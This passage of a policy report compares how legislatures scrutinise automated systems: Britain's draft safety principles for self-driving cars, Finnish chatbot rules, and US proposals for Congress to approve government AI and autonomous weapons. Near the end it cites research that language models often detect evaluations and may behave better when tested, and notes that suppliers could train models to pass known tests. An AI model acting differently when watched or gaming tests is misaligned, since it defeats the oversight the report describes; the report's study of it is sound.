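The rules on automated advice are closer to changing. Since 2023, agencies' chatbots have been allowed to give only advice that the agency has checked beforehand, which rules out many AI systems. Hallitus' *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), a government bill, would relax this rule from 1 January 2027 or soon afterwards. Agencies would have to ensure before launch that the advice was lawful, monitor it in use and let people talk to a human. The Constitutional Law Committee called such rules necessary in 2025 and urged the government to finish work on them.

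Researchers who commented on the draft wanted firmer safeguards. The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026) raised the issues of profiling, the quality of advice and legal protection. TrustM, a project at Aalto University, recommended human oversight and consultation with the people affected.

Under the bill, a chatbot still could not decide a case. But if it wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify for a benefit, that person may never apply. They then could not use the right to free reconsideration, which begins only once an agency has made a decision.

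## Britain's safety principles for self-driving vehicles

Britain plans to let learned systems drive cars, but Parliament must first approve a statement of principles on how safe the cars should be and how they should behave. The government published a draft in June 2026 and intends to ask for approval in 2027. The draft contains no tests, pass marks or error rates, so members will vote only on objectives and constraints.

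### What Parliament wrote into the Act

Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to set out principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The first aim is more demanding because the average across all drivers includes those who are drunk or distracted, so a car could be safer than average and still drive worse than a careful person.

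The statement takes effect only if both Houses vote for it, and the minister cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until they do. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft, explains how the government would use the statement. The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely without a driver. The minister must publish a yearly assessment of the authorised fleet, including how far its performance is consistent with the statement. The regulator that monitors vehicles in use may consult the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a penalty. A duty to have regard is weaker than a duty to comply, so the minister could probably authorise a vehicle that fell somewhat short on one principle.

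Parliament had to ask for this vote. In a 2023 memorandum, the Department for Transport proposed a version of the negative procedure, like the one used for changes to the Highway Code. In its *3rd Report of Session 2023–24* (2023), the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee criticised several of the bill's 35 delegated powers, but not this one. Other peers objected during the bill's committee stage, and the government gave way in January 2024. In its *Supplementary Memorandum concerning the Delegated Powers in the Bill* (2024), the department accepted that the first statement needed positive approval because the principles were novel. The amendments that made this change also put the "careful and competent" standard into the bill.

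### The detail that kept moving

The House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* (2023) called that standard "too weak and too vague" when it was still only a government ambition. The government refused to set a clearer threshold and pointed to the coming statement, as the committee noted in its reaction to the bill. When the committee's chair raised the matter again in a 2024 debate, the minister replied that the standard was "an ambition rather than a detail" and that the statement would provide the detail (Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] Debate*).

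Bill Esterson, speaking for the Labour opposition, proposed replacing the bill's phrase "an acceptably safe standard" with "a high standard of safety", according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024). The Act kept "acceptably safe". The Department for Transport had argued in 2023 that the principles would be too detailed to put in an act. The principles might, for example, describe what dangerous driving by a machine looks like.

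The Labour government's draft, published in June 2026, is much less detailed than that. Each principle has a sentence or two of explanation, and the safety standard is the legal minimum. The department plans a separate consultation on how authorisation will work. The definition that the Transport Committee asked for in 2023 has therefore moved from the bill to the statement, and then to a process that Parliament will not vote on in the same way.

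### The ten draft principles

Under the draft in the Department for Transport paper, self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. keep control "at all times", driving smoothly even when something unexpected happens;
3. "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively";
4. adapt to the road and the weather, and keep "safe margins";
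5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety "for all", without a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users;
7. interact safely with everyone on the road, particularly those most at risk in a collision, such as cyclists, children and disabled people;
8. detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design, and have a strategy for when they might exceed them;
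10. suit the territory where they operate, so that any comparison with human drivers uses similar places and sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers.

The sixth principle is mainly an objective and most of the others are constraints, but the draft neither sets thresholds for them nor ranks them. The Department for Transport's 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* acknowledges that drivers are sometimes right to break a rule, for instance to let an ambulance pass. In that situation the first and eighth principles conflict. A human driver can decide on the spot, but a developer has to specify the car's response in advance or train it on examples that determine the response.

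### What would count as a breach

The first principle is the easiest to check, because a regulator can count how often a vehicle runs a red light or speeds. The third, on hazards, needs more interpretation. The table compares three ways of driving past a row of parked vans when a child might run out from behind them, assuming that every vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared. For the human drivers, it uses a reaction time of 1.6 seconds, which respondents to the call for evidence said courts consider reasonable.

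| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who does not slow down | 30 mph | 1.6 seconds | 34 metres |
| Person who slows down for the vans | 20 mph | 1.6 seconds | 20 metres |
| Invented self-driving system that does not slow down | 30 mph | 0.5 seconds | 20 metres |

The system is as safe as the person who slowed down if safety is judged by stopping distance, but its behaviour shows that it failed to anticipate the hazard. The department bases its principles on behaviour, which suggests that the system would not meet them, but the draft does not make this clear.

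To show that its car met this principle, a manufacturer could model a careful human driver, compare the car with the model in thousands of simulated scenes, and back up the results with track and road tests. Someone would have to choose a pass mark, the share of scenes in which the car may do worse than the model. Once the car was on the road, a high rate of near misses could reveal a breach, but the government would first have to define a near miss, as some respondents asked it to do.

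To meet the sixth principle, a manufacturer would need to show before launch that the car reliably recognises each group of road users, including wheelchair users and children. After launch, the natural measure is injuries per mile in each group, but a small fleet produces too few injuries for that rate to be reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful drivers seriously injure one cyclist every 100 million miles, and that a fleet of 500 self-driving cars covers 20 million miles a year. If the cars were twice as dangerous to cyclists as careful drivers, the fleet would have about a two-in-three chance of going a year without seriously injuring one. To be 95 per cent confident that the cars were no more dangerous than careful drivers, the regulator would need about 300 million miles without such an injury, which would take the fleet 15 years.

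Even perfect data would not determine what counts as "disproportionate". If serious injuries fell by half among car passengers but rose by 5 per cent among motorcyclists, the roads might be safer overall, but somebody would still have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable.

### Measurable standards or general principles

The Department for Transport received 80 responses to the 2025 call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. Its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), gives no figure for how many wanted a measurable standard. Some respondents asked for clear thresholds that would mean something to the public as well as to regulators. One suggestion was that the cars should be ten times safer than human drivers. A few doubted that "careful and competent" could be measured at all, because case law provides no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving.

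Several industry respondents thought it unhelpful to compare the vehicles with human drivers. They preferred to rely on the safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument, supported by evidence, that its system is free from unreasonable risk. A draft United Nations regulation would require one, and the government expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. Critics replied that relying on safety cases put too much trust in manufacturers' own documents, and some compared the approach unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. Others proposed checking design and engineering before launch and comparing the cars with human drivers later, as data accumulated.

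Of the 53 respondents who answered a question about using the principles before launch, 45 per cent agreed with the department's approach and 23 per cent disagreed. Many supporters still wanted to know how officials would assess compliance. According to the department's breakdown, no disability group responded, although the seventh principle mentions disabled people.

The department rejected a numerical target. It argued that early British fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, that accident rates vary between types of road, and that collision figures arrive too late to help with a first authorisation. The cyclist example shows that it was right about fleet size.

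It is less convincing for the yearly assessment of a mature fleet. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a driver. Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. Counting all injuries reveals differences sooner than counting only serious ones, which are rarer. Waymo appears to have used ordinary drivers for comparison, not careful ones, but its research shows that a large operator can report results for each group of road users. The statement could specify which figures the annual report must contain without setting a number for authorisation.

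The department reasons that if cars behave like careful and competent drivers, they will be as safe as those drivers. This reasoning works fairly well for people. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because someone who handles one junction sensibly will usually handle the next one the same way. But a machine-learning system may drive well in every tested scene and badly in one that looks only slightly different. Some respondents also warned that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in a particular situation. A whole fleet running the same software could then repeat the mistake.

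The standard could also be defined without a statistic. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Members of the public suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark in workshops the department commissioned. MPs could debate either benchmark without reading a safety case, but the draft includes neither.

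### What the two Houses will decide

| Decision | Who makes it | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety aim | Parliament, in the 2024 Act | Already decided |
| First statement of principles | Transport secretary | Both Houses must approve it |
| Revised statement | Transport secretary | Either House can block it within 40 days |
| General requirements for authorisation | Transport secretary, in regulations | Negative procedure, under the 2023 bill |
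| Tests and pass marks | Department and its agencies | No vote |
| Authorising a vehicle, and any special conditions | Transport secretary | No vote |
| Software updates | Companies, under those conditions | No vote |

The Act gives the Houses no power to amend the statement, so they will have to accept or reject it whole, as with the business-rates formulas. A document they are not asked to approve may do the most to define careful driving. It is a set of competencies for self-driving cars, which the two government agencies that run driving tests and certify vehicles adapted from the framework used by driving examiners. The agencies wrote it for commercial pilot schemes, but the department expects it to support authorisation too.

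Software updates are the most likely way for a learned system to change after approval. Parallel Parliament's *All 12 contributions to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Ministerial Extracts Only)* records the minister Lord Davies of Gower telling peers in 2023 that any safety-critical change to a self-driving feature would require reauthorisation. Somebody still has to decide which changes are safety-critical, and retraining a system to handle roundabouts better might also alter how it treats cyclists. The department considered a principle on updates but left updates to the conditions of each authorisation. It also left cyber security and explainability, the ability to say why a car acted as it did, out of the principles.

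Parliament has less control over revisions of the statement than over the first version. The minister must again consult representatives of the industry, road users and road safety groups, and then lay the new text before both Houses. It takes effect after 40 days, not counting long breaks, unless either House objects. Lord Davies presented this flexibility as a way to raise standards as the technology improves. A minister could also use it to delete the protection for particular groups of road users, since the Act's two aims do not mention them. The Act does not set a date for review.

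### Whether broad principles are enough

The department has a good argument for keeping technical tests out of a parliamentary vote. Its 2023 memorandum lists possible uses from airport shuttles to long-distance lorries. A self-driving car on a motorway has to react to overhead signs, while a bus may need to notice someone flagging it down. No single list of tests would suit them all, and a list written in 2027 might soon be out of date. MPs also know from experience what careful driving looks like, but few could judge whether a simulation is realistic.

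But hardly anyone would vote against keeping control of a vehicle or responding to hazards. Like the European Parliament's border decision, the draft contains nothing that members can test, and the department could later defend a wide range of pass marks as consistent with it. The need for flexibility also doesn't explain why the draft leaves out choices that require no engineering. Members could decide which principle takes priority when two conflict, or how much extra risk to one group is acceptable in return for safer roads overall.

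The Act leaves one important choice open, because it lets the statement set a standard higher than careful and competent driving. The department chose the minimum. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the draft UN regulation would delay the cars and their safety benefits. But the consultation paper also cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. Legislators are well placed to settle this disagreement.

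Rejecting the statement would also be easier than rejecting the Arkansas home-care rule was, since nobody would lose a service they depend on. But it would delay companies, and if the cars are as safe as the department hopes, some people would die in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

### The position in December 2026

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation also broadly backed it (CIHT, 2026). The government does not appear to have published its response by the start of December. The roads minister, Lightwood, told Parliament that the final statement would come before it in 2027 (*New consultation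 on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027.

The Transport Committee seems to have played only a small part so far in 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) summarises an update that the committee received from Lightwood in June, and there is no sign of an inquiry into the draft. The committee still has time to hold one. It could ask the department to publish the examiners' competencies and some proposed pass marks before the vote, while the minister can still change the text and needs both Houses to agree to it. If it waits, members will probably first see the final statement in the single short debate that instruments usually get.

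## Proposals that the US Congress approve government AI systems

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the US Congress vote on individual AI systems, whereas British MPs will vote on safety principles for self-driving vehicles without considering a particular vehicle. The president would describe a system in detail, and officials could not use it for certain purposes until Congress had passed a law approving it. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 would require a similar vote before the military fielded most fully autonomous weapons.

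Both followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that a company's stance could not restrain the government, which would buy from someone else, and that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. O'Keefe agrees that Congress should settle many of these questions by statute, but doubts that rules written in advance can cover enough.

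### How O'Keefe's approval would work

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where AI could most endanger the constitutional order and where remedies after the event are weak. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home.
2. Congress bans AI in those functions unless a statute allows it. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and suppliers who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.
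3. The same law exempts "narrow" AI systems, which are unlikely to replace many officials, and all testing and development.
4. Agencies build prototypes with a generous budget. They brief the relevant committees and ask which tests to run.
5. The president submits a proposal for one deployment. It covers the models, the safeguards, the test results, who may operate the system and for what purposes, and which later changes the agency may make.
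6. Congress and the executive negotiate. Members can add reporting duties, an expiry date, or a clause that cancels the approval if the agency breaks a condition.
7. Congress approves the amended proposal by ordinary legislation, which the president signs. The ban still applies to every other system.

O'Keefe imagines a system that combines purchased data, intelligence, camera footage and records such as mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends whom to prosecute. It would probably find thousands of unnoticed crimes. But a government could direct it at political opponents and leave allies alone, and defendants can rarely prove selective prosecution.

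This procedure would give members test results, a power to amend and a chance to influence the design early, which is much more than British MPs or Arkansas legislators had. But it would probably not have applied to the systems those legislators faced. The Arkansas home-care algorithm and Pennsylvania's risk score were both narrow tools in O'Keefe's sense. The proposal is meant to stop a government from abusing concentrated power, so a benefit formula that harms people without anyone noticing would need some other check.

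### The comparison with Senate confirmation

O'Keefe's main argument starts with soldiers and civil servants. They have their own values and can go to prison for breaking the law, so a president who wants something illegal done has to find many people willing to do it. But developers could build an AI system that obeys every order.

The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm the most senior officials but not every clerk, because senators have little time and a single clerk can do only limited harm. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of who leads the department.

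Congressional staff could test an AI system on thousands of cases, which makes it easier to judge in one respect than a nominee, who can rehearse for a hearing. But an update can change an approved system overnight, whereas a confirmed official remains the same person. The Senate also doesn't always review nominees carefully. In September 2025 it changed its procedure so that it could confirm many nominees in a single vote, and then confirmed 48 together. Congress might likewise approve AI systems in batches if dozens were waiting.

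O'Keefe also argues for judging particular systems instead of trying to write complete rules, because laws have gaps that a capable AI system could exploit without breaking any rule. AI companies already face this problem when they write specifications for their language models, so they combine firm prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon, with general descriptions of good character for situations that no rule covers. Congress could hardly define good character in a statute, but members could ask whether a given system shows it, much as senators do with a nominee. Experts can also judge whether the tests of one system were adequate, even though nobody can prescribe every useful test in advance.

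The European Parliament's experience supports this. Members found the fault in the investment formula because they could test it, whereas they had nothing to test in the border-profiling decision. However, it is harder to agree on a model's character than on arithmetic. Two members could read the same transcripts of a model's behaviour and reach opposite conclusions, particularly if they belonged to different parties.

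### Gillibrand's vote on autonomous weapons

Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would ban the Defense Department from developing, buying or using weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. It exempts some systems, including those that defend a base or a ship under human supervision, if the secretary of defence certifies that they meet certain conditions.

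For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary could send a request to the armed services committees of both chambers. In a classified annex, the secretary would explain why the mission needs such a weapon, where and against what it would operate, how it would comply with the law of war, what safeguards would prevent unintended escalation, and what human judgment would remain. The department could field the weapon only if Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval, which needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, like any other law.

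The bill sets a fast timetable. A member must introduce the resolution within 30 days of the request. If the committee has not reported it 20 days later, it goes to the full chamber. Senators may not amend it and may debate it for at most ten hours, so a minority cannot block it by prolonging debate. The bill has no equivalent rule forcing the House to take up the resolution. An approval lasts three years, and to renew it the secretary must certify that the weapon has stayed within its approved limits.

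The draft has several weaknesses. Its list of documents for the annex omits test results, although the bill requires a summary of testing for the exempted defensive weapons. For other autonomous weapons, a general duty to notify the committees would give them such a summary 15 days before deployment, possibly after the vote. The ban also covers development, so the department might have to ask for permission before it had anything to test. O'Keefe avoids this problem by exempting development.

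The bill requires the resolution to name the weapon and its missions, but the text it prescribes for the resolution approves only "the autonomous weapon system described in the request" of a given date. Members would therefore vote on a sentence whose meaning depends largely on a classified annex. The department must also report substantial changes to the algorithms of exempted weapons, but the section on approvals has no rule about software changes during the three years. Redrafting could fix all of this.

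More important, Congress would not vote on software that recommends targets for lethal strikes. Such software would need only a senior official's written approval and notice to the committees, and in extraordinary circumstances the notice could arrive 48 hours after the system was in use. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, reports that the US military has already used AI targeting tools in combat, where they helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The anthropologist Roberto González told the magazine that it was misleading to say the bill would "prohibit" military AI when an under secretary could approve such uses.

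### Limits that an official can waive

Other bills would set limits by statute without giving Congress a vote on each system. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* of March 2026 would prohibit three uses of military AI, according to a summary from her office: launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance at home, and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The defence secretary could waive the limits on autonomous weapons by showing "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security, according to Responsible Statecraft.

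| | O'Keefe's proposal | Gillibrand's bill | Slotkin's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | AI in functions such as investigation and prosecution | Military AI, with a vote on autonomous weapons | Military AI |
| Who grants an exception | Congress, by ordinary act | Congress, by fast-track joint resolution | Defence secretary, by waiver |
| Can members change the terms? | Yes | No | No vote |
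| If Congress does nothing | The ban stays | The ban stays | The waiver stands |

A secretary can sign a waiver in an hour, which is an advantage in wartime. Gillibrand's bill has no emergency exception to the vote. John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, told Responsible Statecraft that waivers are common in national security bills, but he preferred a vote for weapons that could kill civilians with little human intervention. A short emergency waiver that lapsed unless Congress approved the weapon, like an instrument under Britain's urgent affirmative procedure, would allow a fast decision and still give Congress a vote.

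Senator Adam Schiff's bill would, according to MeriTalk, keep ultimate authority over the use of force with a named commander and require the department to review a weapon again whenever its AI capabilities changed significantly. These repeat reviews deal with updates better than Gillibrand's three-year approval does, but the department would be reviewing its own weapons.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

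None of these bills has become law. The most likely route for any of them is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors at its launch and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence act.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft containing rules on AI and autonomous weapons on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the Republican majority accepted language based largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, realistic testing and records of how they select targets. AI could play no part in deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But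 the Pentagon would review its own systems, and Liang mentions no vote by Congress on individual weapons. The office that would check the testing also faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

The House version is less specific and mainly tells the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the update would have to cover software that plans operations and recommends targets. This would extend the rules to the systems that Gillibrand's vote leaves out, but let the Pentagon decide what the rules require.

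The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet voted. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders might release the final package within days. It was not yet clear which limits on military AI the package would include.

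### Why a committee's vote is not enough

O'Keefe and Gillibrand would both require a full act of Congress, which takes much more work than the committee approval used in Arkansas. They have little choice, because the US Constitution does not let Congress give a committee a binding vote on what the executive does.

The leading case is *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. A statute let either chamber of Congress overturn such decisions by its own vote. In 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without a debate, a recorded vote or printed copies of the resolution for members. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that an act of this kind, which changes the legal rights of people outside Congress, is legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto. A vote by one committee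 fails this test even more clearly than a vote by one chamber.

In dissent, Justice Byron White pointed out that agencies make binding rules without a vote in either chamber. He argued that if Congress may give agencies that much power, it should be able to keep a check on how they use it. This is a strong practical point, and Congress has continued to write committee approval requirements into spending laws since 1983. Agencies often comply because the same committees help set their budgets, but nobody can enforce the requirements in court.

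Because of *Chadha*, Congress has much more power when the president needs a new law than when Congress does. Congress can block arms sales abroad only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. Faisal reports that the 2026 defence package would give Congress 30 days to block some licences for chip exports, a power that may prove just as weak. Under a default ban, the president needs the law, and Congress can refuse by not passing it.

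This advantage lasts only until Congress approves a system. To withdraw approval early, Congress would have to pass another law, probably over a veto. An expiry date returns the decision to Congress without requiring a two-thirds majority, so it matters more in Washington than it would in London.

State constitutions vary on whether a legislative committee can block agency rules. In Wisconsin, a committee of ten legislators could block rules before or after they took effect, in some cases indefinitely. It had held up a rule against conversion therapy by licensed therapists and an update to the commercial building code. In July 2025 the state's Supreme Court struck down these powers by four votes to three in *Evers v. Marklein*. The court reasoned, much as in *Chadha*, that the committee was changing people's legal rights without a bill passing both chambers and going to the governor. Arkansas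 avoided this problem only by amending its constitution.

### Whether language models follow their specifications

O'Keefe's proposal would often involve language models, whose developers publish specifications of how they should behave. If models reliably followed these specifications, members of Congress could learn most of what they needed to know by reading them. In 2025, researchers tested whether models do follow them reliably.

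*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' published specifications. The researchers' software split the specifications into more than 100 statements about behaviour, wrote prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. This should be a fairly easy test, because a company's models ought to meet its standards when another of its models is the judge. The researchers still found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

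In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that a specification does not settle. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as a business's profits and social fairness, and put them to 12 leading models from four companies. The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. When OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another, it was 5 to 13 times as common for all of them to break the company's specification. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately, which suggests that the specification was unclear in places.

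The researchers chose difficult cases, so these results do not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Developers have also replaced the tested models, and newer ones may do better. But even if a model followed its specification perfectly, members who approved the text would not know what the model would do where the specification leaves a conflict unresolved. Britain's draft principles for self-driving cars leave similar conflicts unresolved.

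A committee considering O'Keefe's crime-finding system would therefore need evidence like this:

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and the standing instructions the agency gives it | The text that tells the model which offences to look for |
| Results for each important rule, with the number of cases | How often it recommended charging someone whom the evidence cleared |
| Cases in which rules conflict | Strong evidence of a crime in records the system should not have searched |
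| Matched cases | Pairs of files that differ only in which party the person gave money to |
| Records from a trial in which officials made the decisions | How often experienced prosecutors disagreed with the system, and why |

A language model's behaviour depends heavily on its standing instructions, which are easy to overlook and which an official can rewrite in minutes without changing the model. A system could pass every matched test and start targeting opponents a month later, so an approval would also have to require secure records of who changed the instructions.

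Testers also need to run enough cases to detect rare failures. A system that made 2 million recommendations a year and broke an important rule once in every 1,000 would commit 2,000 breaches a year. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. A language model can work through that many written cases in an afternoon, whereas a fleet of self-driving cars would need years to gather comparable evidence.

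The difficulty is making the test cases realistic. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so it is worth checking the results against a supervised trial on real work.

### Gridlock, party loyalty, secrecy and updates

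O'Keefe considers the state of Congress perhaps the most compelling objection. A gridlocked and polarised legislature might take years over technical decisions, or refuse systems that the government needs. O'Keefe replies that rapid automation of the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous, and that Congress has made detailed decisions before. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and members still decide major weapons purchases.

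These precedents show that Congress can deal with detail, but they don't show that it would do so in time. Ending Senate debate on an ordinary bill generally requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. If approvals stalled, agencies would be tempted to describe a working system as "narrow" or as an extended test. O'Keefe recognises that the exemption for testing needs careful drafting, and the exemption for narrow systems needs it at least as much.

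Congress could also refuse a system more easily at the first vote than at the second, because nobody would depend on it before the agency introduced it. By the time the approval expired, the agency might have let go the staff who used to do the work. Congress would then be in much the same position as the Arkansas legislators, for whom the consequences of refusing had become too serious. Members could guard against this by requiring the agency to remain able to do the work without the system. Gillibrand's bill already requires fallback procedures for high-consequence military AI.

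Partisanship creates the opposite risk, that Congress approves too readily. The danger O'Keefe describes is greatest when the president's party controls both chambers. Its members would then be under pressure to approve whatever the president submitted. The 60-vote rule gives the minority party some protection, but Gillibrand's fast track removes it, which makes one-party approval easier as well as reducing gridlock. O'Keefe would create a congressional AI office with separate staff for each party, but concedes that such resources are unlikely to wake Congress "from its current slumber".

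To deal with secrecy, O'Keefe proposes giving that office cleared staff and secure computers so that members of Congress could examine and try out classified systems. This would improve on the EU's border-profiling rules, whose indicators legislators cannot see. But much of the best criticism in the other cases came from outsiders, including the Arkansas home-care recipients and the fund companies that attacked the investment formula. With a classified system, congressional staff would have to find the faults without outside help. Agencies could reduce this problem for domestic systems by publishing the specification and test results and keeping only sensitive investigative methods secret.

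O'Keefe suggests that each approval list the updates an agency may make. Security fixes and interface improvements could go ahead, while new and riskier uses would need another vote. Switching to a newer model for the same job is harder to classify, because the system's behaviour might change even though its purpose would not. AI companies release new models every few months, and agencies will usually want the newer one. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports legislative oversight, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improved. Congress could not vote on every new model, but it could let the agency switch if the new one did at least as well on the tests that members saw before the original vote. Staff would have to keep some of the test cases secret, or suppliers could train their models to pass them.

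## What evidence there is that expert staff improve scrutiny

O'Keefe's plan for votes on AI systems would work only if Congress had people who could test the systems. Several of the earlier cases also seem to call for expert staff. Nobody gave British MPs worked examples of the business-rates formula, and no engineer told Finnish legislators what they would lose by deleting the duty to test. But most research on expert staff measures something broader than whether a committee finds the fault in a formula.

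### Studies of American legislatures

American states are useful for this research because they pay and equip their legislators very differently. Thirty-four of them also require legislative review of some or all executive agency regulations (Ballotpedia, *34 states require legislative review of all or some executive agency regulations*, 2026).

Boushey and McGrath (2016), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States*, counted about 291,000 rules that state agencies proposed between 1990 and 2010. For each state and year, they compared the number of rules with the gap in pay between senior officials and legislators, on the theory that better pay attracts people with more expertise. When the gap widened by $1,000, agencies proposed just over one more rule a year. They proposed about 286 rules a year on average, so widening the gap by $10,000 would mean roughly 4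 per cent more. In Louisiana, where the gap varied most, the estimate implies almost 60 extra rules a year.

The study compares each state with itself over time, so fixed differences between states cannot explain the result. Other changes over the period could, and Boushey and McGrath mention new federal demands on the states as one possibility. The study also provides little evidence about staff. Session length and spending per legislator, which are closer to the resources a committee can use, had no detectable effect on the number of proposed rules. A larger number of rules is also not in itself a sign of poor scrutiny.

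Bolton and Thrower (2015) looked at staff directly in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*. They counted executive orders, the president's instructions to federal agencies, for each year from 1905 to 2013. Before 1945, presidents issued 55 per cent more orders in years when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress than in other years. After 1945, they issued 10 per cent fewer.

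Bolton and Thrower attribute the reversal to the growth of Congress's own resources. Congressional committees had just over 300 staff in 1914 and have more than 3,000 today. Before 1946, Congress typically borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. The published estimates imply that opposition control of a chamber is associated with about 36 per cent more executive orders when committees have 300 staff, and about 21 per cent fewer when they have 3,000. The effect changes sign at roughly 1,100 staff.

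These figures are less precise than they look. The opposing party controlled a chamber in only six years between 1905 and 1944, though it helps that Bolton and Thrower got similar results with other measures of disagreement between the president and Congress. They also had records of committee staff for only three years in that period (1914, 1930 and 1935), and estimated the rest by drawing straight lines between the known figures. Much else changed in the 1940s, too. For example, a 1946 law made agencies announce many of their plans and take public comments. The study cannot separate the effect of the staff from the effects of these other changes.

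A fall in executive orders may also partly reflect a switch to other instruments. *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, which covers 1946 to 2020, finds that presidents facing an opposition Congress turn to memoranda and other less visible instruments. Agencies also find ways to avoid attention. The political scientist Rachel Potter found that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and keep the process short, according to the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*. A department facing a better-staffed committee could likewise move a threshold from a regulation to a manual.

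Formal powers seem to matter as well as staff. Gerber, Maestas and Dometrius (2005), in *State Legislative Influence over Agency Rulemaking*, found that agency heads considered legislatures more influential when the legislatures had stronger powers to review rules in advance. The effect was weaker where the governor could check the review, as in Pennsylvania. These findings reflect officials' beliefs, but an official who expects an objection may well change a rule before legislators see it. Boushey and McGrath (2015), in *The Gift of Gridlock*, studied more than 150,000 state rules and found that divided government increased rulemaking most where legislatures had no veto. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, found that governors act alone more freely when an opposing legislature lacks the votes to retaliate.

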